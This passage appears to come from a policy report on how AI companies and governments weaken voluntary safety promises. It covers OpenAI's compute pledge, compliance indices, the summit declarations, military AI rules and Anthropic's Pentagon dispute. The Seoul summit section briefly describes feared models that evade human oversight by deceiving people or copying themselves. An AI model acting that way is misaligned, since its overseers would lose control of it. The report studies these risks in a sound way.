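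It is less certain that this was normalization in Vaughan's sense. A manager who knowingly trades thoroughness for speed is making a deliberate choice, and a tester who calls the result reckless does not see it as normal. Showing that OpenAI's standards drifted would require internal records of what staff considered an adequate test in 2023 and in 2025.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The company made an unusually specific promise to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

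In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups (Goldman, 2024). Days later Fortune (2024) reported that the team had never received the 20 per cent. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. According to Quartz, one of them said the company had never made clear whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz.

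That August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". On this reading, it didn't matter how much the Superalignment team had received, because work elsewhere counted too. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI had said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligent AI, and "safety efforts" could also include work such as filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT.

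As OpenAI grows, the pledge also shrinks as a share of its computing power, because it covers only what the company had secured by July 2023. If the total has since grown tenfold, the promised 20 per cent is now 2 per cent. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a brief summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team received 1 to 2 per cent. The summary doesn't give the total used to calculate that share, so the figure doesn't show how far OpenAI fell short.

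The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an account of what it has spent. If Fortune's sources are right, the company departed from a policy it publicly maintained, for at least the first ten months. Its own staff may not have been able to tell. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was compartmentalized, and said "I could never really tell what we had promised". This resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy, and would make it hard for even a conscientious employee to object.

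### Scoring the White House commitments

Reports from insiders show what happened at one company at one time, so researchers need a common set of questions to compare companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then checked the public documents that each of the 16 signatories had released by the end of 2024, and gave the company a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met.

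The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent and Apple last with 13.3. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6. Apple signed alone in July 2024. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better. Size may also matter, since most of that group were large developers with plenty of staff to write documents. Inflection, a much smaller company in the same group, scored 36.7 per cent.

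Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another because Palantir scores zero in the text and full marks in the tables, but this area comes last either way. Companies scored highest, at 92.2 per cent, on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them make no models that generate either and got most of their points for that reason.

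A company can score low without having broken its commitments, because only one of the eight, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. It might guard its model weights well and say nothing about how, since a detailed description of its defences would help a thief. Agreements with governments or other companies may also prevent it from disclosing what it has shared with them.

The method can miss breaches too. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. This treats companies equally, but it means nothing a former employee told a journalist could lower a score. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undercut it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on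 its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Every company got a point for taking part in an information-sharing forum because it had joined a government consortium, whether or not it shared any information there.

The commitments themselves made scoring harder. The two people who scored each indicator initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or about 76 per cent. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time on yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer. If careful readers disagree this often about whether a company has kept a promise, the company can often choose the reading that suits it.

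### The AI Safety Index

Wang and colleagues measured a single moment, whereas the Future of Life Institute repeats its *AI Safety Index*, whose fourth edition was published in July 2026. That edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing. Institute staff collected evidence up to June 3, including press reports and survey answers. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

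| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four got a lower grade in July and only Meta got a higher one. OpenAI's fall means very little, because it missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by 0.02. The institute had also added one reviewer and two indicators on current harms, one of them about military use. Current harms make up a sixth of the overall score, so losing a whole grade there would lower the total by only about 0.17. DeepSeek and xAI fell by more than that, so the new indicators alone don't explain their results. But xAI had also, for the first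 time, failed to return the survey, so the reviewers had less evidence about it.

The three companies with failing grades and Alibaba Cloud, which barely passed, had all ignored the survey. They may be secretive because they have little to report, or the reviewers may have marked them down partly for secrecy. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies tell it.

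Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. It said customers can download its models and add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models (quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). This is a fair objection to any indicator that assumes the developer controls how people use its model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral also failed on governance and safety frameworks, since a company can release its weights and still publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers.

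Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The institute is open about this. When it released the previous edition, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants", according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. One of the July reviewers founded Encode, whose general counsel had in February publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework. The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one harsh reviewer changed a result.

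Two of the indicators are harder to defend. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute promoted. A company could decline both for reasons unrelated to how safely it works. They are two of ten indicators in one area, so their effect is probably small, but it can't be calculated because the reviewers choose their own weights. The index is still useful, but its grades are best read as the opinions of informed critics, and the evidence behind them is more valuable.

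### What happened in the chemical industry

Researchers studying the chemical industry had better data. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the main American trade association for chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow codes of good practice on safety and pollution. The association set no explicit penalties for members that broke the codes.

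Andrew King and Michael Lenox assessed the programme in 2000 in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. American law required factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined, so they could compare members with non-members. They found that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and that after the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the reputation of membership without doing what it requires.

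This kind of comparison can't rule out that members differed from non-members in some other way, or that the programme put pressure on the whole industry. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later matched similar plants and followed them to 2001. They found that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

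The White House study seems to show the opposite. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading AI developers, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other signatories averaged 40.7 per cent. But Wang and colleagues scored what companies had published, while King and Lenox measured factory emissions. Scoring chemical companies on their published safety codes would probably have put Responsible Care members first too. AI has no equivalent of the emissions register that would provide comparable figures on actual harm or near misses from every developer, so nobody can yet repeat the chemical study.

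### Measuring erosion

A compliance score can rise because a company has weakened its promise. Shortly before Anthropic adopted a six-month interval between evaluations in 2024, it finished its evaluations three days late. Under the new interval, they would have been almost three months early. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic met its current deadline would have recorded an improvement.

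Measuring erosion therefore requires comparing successive texts as well as checking conduct. Researchers can fix a set of situations in advance, such as a model that can do a junior researcher's job or a test result that is too unclear to interpret, and compare what each version of a framework requires in them. They should compare each new version with the first one as well as the one before it. NASA's mistake was to judge each flight against the last. If a company cut its testing time by a quarter with every release, no single cut would look drastic, but 26 weeks of testing would shrink to less than a week after twelve releases.

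The texts alone would also be misleading, since Anthropic paused training twice in the year after it dropped its pause commitment. A record of conduct should use the same indicators each time: how many hours testers spent on a model, whether they had the version the company released, how much computing power went to safety research, and how often managers granted exceptions. It should cover every release, including those where nothing went wrong, because NASA's managers missed the effect of cold by looking only at flights with damage. If researchers change an indicator, they should score at least one year using both the old and new versions, so that readers can distinguish changes in the companies' conduct from changes in the measure.

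Testing hours and the number of exceptions don't show whether a shorter test is worse. A company could find out by occasionally running the old, longer test on a model that has passed the new one, and publishing how many dangerous abilities the shorter test missed. If it missed none, the months OpenAI once spent on testing were partly wasted, and the shorter test is an improvement.

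## State promises on AI safety and military use

Comparing each new text with the first is especially useful for declarations by states, because governments replace them instead of amending them. A new declaration can leave out an earlier promise that nobody has broken or repealed. Officials and journalists work from the latest text, and after two or three rounds few of them remember the first, so the promise erodes.

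Such an omission would not count as a repeal in treaty law. Under Article 59 of the Vienna Convention, a later treaty ends an earlier one only if all the parties to the first join the second, and either they intended the second to govern the subject or the two cannot be applied together. If governments held their declarations to that standard, everything they promised about AI at their first summits would still stand, but hardly any government acts as if it does.

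### Four summits

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were worried about cyberattacks, biotechnology and "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on these risks.

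Ministers went further in Seoul six months later. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), they wrote that a model could pose severe risks by helping terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France.

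The UK government told the press that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers had promised less. They planned to look for thresholds together with companies and academics, and did not say that every country would adopt the same ones. Still, the plan did specify a topic and a date. In *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, published shortly before the French summit, the think tank CFG urged the Seoul signatories to take the first steps towards international thresholds at the summit.

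The statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), held in Paris that February, deals with access to AI, jobs, energy and the digital divide. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits and wrote that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic drafting, noting something means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi a year later, does not mention the earlier summits or use the words "risk" or "safety".

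| Summit text | Strongest words about danger | Thresholds for severe risk | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None, but a plan to build a shared understanding of the risks | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "severe risks", including weapons and evasion of human oversight | Proposals to be ready before the Paris summit | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
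| Paris, February 2025 | "risks of AI to information integrity" | None | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "potential security aspects" | None | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, Britain, China and Russia |

Of the 27 countries whose ministers signed in Seoul, 21 also endorsed the Paris statement, which does not explain what happened to the proposals. The other six were Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United States. The ministers had aimed to deliver the proposals before the Paris summit. Once it was over, no government had a deadline left to meet, and the ambition lapsed almost unnoticed.

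The hosts had defensible reasons for changing the subject. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India as widening the agenda to AI's effect on development. Most of the countries in New Delhi do not build frontier models, and many worry more about being left without AI than about losing control of it. A text endorsed by the United States, China and Russia may also help keep those governments meeting. But the Bletchley signatories had covered both poverty and catastrophe in two pages, so later drafters could have broadened the agenda without dropping catastrophic risk. The change met the honest-revision test of being public, but the governments gave no reasons for leaving out the thresholds and did not replace them.

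### Who would not sign in Paris

Britain said it agreed with much of the Paris statement but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. On its face, this is a reasonable objection that the text did too little on safety. Downing Street also denied following the American lead. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to say which part of the statement the government disagreed with. A year later, Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains even less about national security.

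The Law Gazette noted that the United States did not give its reasons. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral institutions and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told delegates, "I am not here to talk about AI safety" and warned against heavy regulation.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended the summit, notes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the *Times* had reported that Washington wanted the statement not to mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text mentions the environment and the UN but not existential risk. If the report was right, the drafters met one of the three American conditions, and the United States still did not sign. The drafters may have been willing to leave out existential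 risk anyway. Speakers at the opening dismissed it as science fiction, and companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

Neither refusal is an objection as international lawyers use the term. Neither government told the others that it no longer wanted risk thresholds, so nobody had a statement to answer.

Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that extreme risks need a separate process, limited to the most advanced models and the countries able to test them. He thinks this would threaten American policy less than a broad summit would, which is plausible. A separate process would also restore one advantage of Bletchley, where the group was small enough to agree on something specific. Its weakness is that it would depend on governments' own testing institutes, which were also changing.

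### New names for the safety institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The government announced the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, along with a new team that would work with the interior ministry on criminal misuse, such as fraud and images of child abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work "won't change", and told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities its staff "have always focussed on".

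The second claim is too simple. When the previous government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to explore all the risks of AI, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control. Kyle narrowed that remit while describing the result as continuity. He does seem to have been right about continuity on severe risks. The AI Security Institute still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and still tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

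The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The center kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies and would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list covers only half of what the Seoul ministers had called severe. It omits models that evade human oversight, although the center was to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. Lutnick also told the center to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a task no safety institute had been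 given before.

By October 2026 the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of September 29 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". What happened to the staff matters more than the names. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, said the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November an Associated Press investigation, carried in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), found that officials had been told to report informally to a White House office. The same investigation, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

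Closer ties to the White House could give the testers more influence over releases, but outsiders can no longer read their findings. The White House also completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

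The summit declarations have never covered military AI. A note on the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits it to "civil applications and use of AI only" and describes this as the approach of the earlier summits. Military AI has separate meetings and texts, and most of the texts rely on a few flexible terms about the role of humans.

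The best-known example is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve every attack, though many people read it that way. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and sets conditions for building such weapons. In 2018 American diplomats told other governments that "appropriate" was a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation.

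Consider four ways of using force:

- An officer studies one building for a week and orders a missile strike on it.
- An officer approves fifty targets that software has proposed, spending a minute on each.
- A ship's crew switches on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, faster than any sailor could react.
- A commander sends drones over an area of a hundred square kilometres to destroy any radar they find in the next six hours, and nobody sees the targets beforehand.

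The phrase can cover all four cases. In the last, the commander used judgment in choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target. This may well be lawful and even careful if the area is open sea. Over a city it would be reckless, but someone in the commander's own department decides whether the level of judgment was "appropriate".

Other parts of the directive are firmer. It calls for realistic testing, and a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its operators intended must stop or seek their input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive that review in urgent cases. These requirements restrain the department more than the directive's famous phrase does, but they are procedures, and an official who follows them all may still approve a weapon that leaves people very little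 to decide.

### The declaration and its second draft

In February 2023 the State Department proposed that other countries adopt similar standards. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a report in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes the proposal as twelve sets of "best practices", including rigorous testing and steps to reduce unintended bias. It was deliberately non-binding. Most states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons wanted a treaty, but the United States preferred guidance on applying existing law. A campaigner from Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

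By the following October no other country had publicly endorsed it. In November the State Department issued a revised version, which more than forty countries endorsed. The revision dropped the request that states keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The first version had also asked military staff to exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment". The revision kept only "appropriate care", which suggests that even the flexible phrase about human judgment was an obstacle to getting endorsements.

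The loss of the nuclear clause did less harm than it might have, because states made the same promise elsewhere. The United States, Britain and France had made it in 2022, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed it for the United States and China in November 2024. Omitting the Seoul thresholds mattered more, because no other joint text included them.

Boulanin recounts in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* that the chair of the 2023 session of the UN talks proposed that those responsible for a weapon should be able, "where feasible", to interrupt or disable it. The United States and Britain objected that the laws of war require no such thing. After several revisions, the states agreed that "control" is needed to comply with the law. Austria regretted the loss of the word "human" before "control", but the states could keep a reference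 to control only by removing that word.

The two governments also resisted language asking for weapons to be reliable, explainable and traceable, although both had adopted similar principles for their own forces. They argued that the laws of war do not contain these principles. This position is legally coherent, but it also shows why voluntary promises appeal to the governments that make them. A government can interpret its own principles as it likes, whereas other states could cite an agreed rule against it.

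### A longer text and fewer signatures

Governments have held a separate series of summits on military AI since February 2023. At the first, in The Hague, 57 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. About 60 endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. They included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The document was still not binding. Its roughly twenty principles included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma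 in which governments want limits but fear restricting themselves while Russia and China move fast.

The civil and military summits went in opposite directions. At the military summit in A Coruña, the drafters made the text slightly more concrete, and the two countries that matter most did not sign. At the civil summit in New Delhi two weeks later, the drafters removed almost everything specific, and nearly every major power signed. The A Coruña result makes a worse headline, but it weakens the commitments less, because the 35 countries that signed have a text that still means something and everyone knows which countries have not accepted it.

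The United States had already shown reluctance in Paris the previous year, when it and Britain also declined a separate statement affirming the need for human oversight in warfare, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. But the American absence in A Coruña reversed a position, since Washington had endorsed both earlier texts. Having accepted the norm twice before stepping back, the United States is not a persistent objector, and it has not renounced its earlier endorsements.

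### How companies dropped their bans

While governments argued about wording, AI companies removed most of their own limits on military work. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The company then rewrote the policy, and The Intercept noticed that this prohibition was gone, though a ban on using OpenAI's services to develop or use weapons remained. OpenAI said that it wanted clear, general rules, and that the old wording had cast doubt on useful work such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency. That criticism is fair, because the old ban would have covered even military payroll software. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve systems that detect and bring down drones. OpenAI described the work as defensive, but a reader of the January policy could have taken its ban on weapons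 to rule out such a partnership.

Meta's licence for its Llama models still forbids military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, which it later extended to allied countries. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, argued that the United States and other democracies would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world standard. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta called that use unauthorised but had no practical way to prevent it, because anyone can download the models. By then the ban mainly restrained customers who respected licences, including the American government. This makes the exception easier to defend, but it also means the ban no longer applies to the armies most likely to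 ask permission.

Google made the largest change. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On February 4, 2025, it replaced them with a version that has no such list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

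Their argument supports some military work. If democracies need capable armed forces, somebody has to build the software, and careful companies may build it better. But that doesn't justify dropping the whole list, including the item on surveillance, as Google did. A company could have permitted logistics and missile defence while still refusing to work on, for example, weapons that choose human targets by themselves. Anthropic tried to keep roughly that kind of limit.

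### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic made exceptions to its usage policy for intelligence agencies in 2024, supplied Claude to classified networks, and won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It still barred customers from using Claude to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or power fully autonomous weapons.

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". Officials said they had no plans to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, but that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree. The Pentagon threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage, or to compel its cooperation under a law for essential production. Amodei pointed out that the two threats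 contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. He refused on February 26. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he thought current models were not reliable enough to run them.

The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the designation. Anthropic accepted a heavy loss and gave its own limits as the reason, which is strong evidence that it was committed to them. But it had dropped its pause commitment that same week. The company seems to have found it easier to keep a narrow rule about what customers may do than a broad one about when to stop its own work.

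OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said it shared Anthropic's concerns, and it accepted "all lawful purposes" with some conditions. One was that the military would not use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause resembles Anthropic's limit but may forbid very little, because the department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires appropriate human judgment and does not generally require control. OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards, such as running its models only in the cloud and keeping its own engineers involved, which may restrain the military more than the contract language does.

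Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had used two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

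The government has a real interest here, because an army cannot easily depend on software whose maker might alter or withdraw it during a war. But nearly every developer can influence its models, so the government could use the same reasoning against any supplier that displeases the Pentagon. It punished a company for refusing to weaken its promise, and companies drafting usage policies now know that a written limit may bring penalties beyond losing the contract. This case differs from most erosion, which happens because nobody punishes a company for weakening its promise.

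### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, in a war whose legal basis is disputed. One strike hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The U.S. military was still using Claude because the phase-out had barely begun.

American forces relied on Maven, a system that Google had once left and Palantir now supplies. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike on the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, in a building that had once been part of the base.

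It is not known whether any AI system proposed the school as a target, ranked it, or only processed a file that people had prepared. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026), but the Pentagon holds the evidence that could settle this. Militaries also make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had used old maps and uncorrected databases.

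The pace of the bombing makes a hurried approval more likely in general, but it does not show how long anyone looked at this building. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, too little time for a single officer to examine each one properly. But if twenty teams shared the work, each had nearly half an hour per target, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets months before.

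Amodei said in June that this use of Claude stayed within the company's limits because a human makes the final decision in such strikes. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in Minab (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). He is right about the wording of the limit, since Anthropic prohibited fully autonomous weapons and a missile that a person has ordered is not one, regardless of how the target was identified.

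This defence would work equally well for almost any strike. Amodei's reason for the limit was that models make mistakes and a person should be there to catch them. To do that, the person needs time to look, a source of information other than the model's output, and the freedom to refuse. An officer who approves a list because the software has always been reliable makes the final decision without providing that protection. An outdated database entry is especially hard to catch, since everything on the screen may agree with it. And if Amodei does not know what Claude did, he can say that the procedure called for a human check, but not whether the check worked.

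A supplier can hardly supervise targeting. Anthropic would need access to classified records to learn what its model contributed to a strike, and a government that sees the company's influence over its own software as a danger is unlikely to grant it. The company could still define its limit more precisely, for example by requiring the person who approves a strike to check the target against a recent image that the model has not interpreted. In a Pentagon contract, this term would at least give military lawyers something specific to ask about. Only the unpublished findings can show whether anyone made such a check in Minab.

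## When a published promise becomes legally binding

Most AI safety promises are public statements rather than contracts signed with a second party, but courts sometimes enforce such statements too. The rules differ for states and companies, and those for states come mainly from a dispute over nuclear tests.

### What France said in 1974

France began testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific in 1966. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in 1973, but France refused to take part. On June 8, 1974, the French president's office announced that France would be ready to move its tests underground after that summer's series. The president and his foreign and defence ministers said much the same over the next four months, in a letter, at press conferences and at the UN.

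In December the judges decided, by nine votes to six, that these statements taken together had legally bound France to stop testing in the atmosphere. France had signed nothing and received nothing in return. The judges declined to rule on whether the tests had been illegal, because Australia and New Zealand already had what they wanted. That result was convenient for the court, since France rejected its authority, and it is far from clear that anyone in the French government had meant to create a legal duty.

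The duty was narrow. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand asked the judges to reopen the case. They refused by twelve votes to three, because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

The International Law Commission (2006) later set out ten guiding principles on such declarations. A declaration can bind a state if:

- the state makes it publicly and shows a will to be bound;
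- the speaker has the authority to commit the state, as heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers always do, and other officials may within their own field;
- its terms are clear and specific.

If the scope of a state's promise is unclear, the interpreter must choose the narrower reading. Courts often do the opposite with commercial contracts, reading an unclear term against the party that drafted it. The narrower reading protects a state's freedom of action, but applying the same rule to an AI company would reward it for writing ambiguously.

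A state also can't withdraw a binding declaration arbitrarily. The Commission judges whether a withdrawal is arbitrary by what the declaration says about withdrawal, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. In the Nuclear Tests judgments, the court refused to read the French statements as reserving "an arbitrary power of reconsideration".

### Does any government's AI promise qualify?

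The summit declarations almost certainly do not bind anyone in this way. An "ambition" to develop proposals on risk thresholds is neither clear nor specific, and nothing suggests that the ministers in Seoul wanted a legal obligation. A 1986 judgment about the border between Mali and Burkina Faso further weakens the case for treating the declarations as binding. Mali's president had told a journalist that his country would accept the findings of a mediation commission. The judges found no binding promise, partly because the two governments could have made an ordinary agreement instead. Governments at an AI summit could also negotiate a treaty, but they have chosen not to.

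The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is the best candidate for a legally binding commitment. The United States, Britain and France wrote in 2022 that they "will maintain" human control over the actions critical to a decision to use them. The promise is fairly specific, and other nuclear powers have an obvious reason to rely on it. But the three governments presented it as responsible practice, which suggests they were not making a legal commitment. Presidents Biden and Xi were vaguer in 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control without saying that either country would maintain it.

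These principles do not cover companies, but the three questions about revocation are still useful for judging company promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does well on the first, because Anthropic calls the policy a "living document" and says it will keep updating it. People disagree about how much anyone relied on the old pause commitment. Anthropic's case is weakest on changed circumstances, because competition was already intense when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, although the company could fairly say that it had expected more regulation by 2026.

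### Promises to customers

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under a test it adopted in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Most states have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce.

Privacy policies show how a voluntary text can become enforceable. No general federal law required American websites to publish a privacy policy, but the FTC began treating published policies as promises in the late 1990s. In 2004 it settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course. The company had promised not to share its customers' information, rented it to marketers anyway, and then rewrote the policy to allow this. The FTC objected to the broken promise. It also objected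 to the company applying the new policy to information collected under the old one, even though the company had a right to revise its policy.

Safety frameworks are harder to challenge under deception law. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday has probably never read the developer's framework, so a false statement in it may not be material to that customer. It is easier to show that the statement mattered to a bank or hospital that asked about safety before buying. A promise about the future, such as a pause commitment, is also difficult to challenge as deceptive, because the company may have meant it at the time. A claim about present conduct, such as "we monitor every internal test", is much easier to challenge, because a prosecutor can compare it with the company's records.

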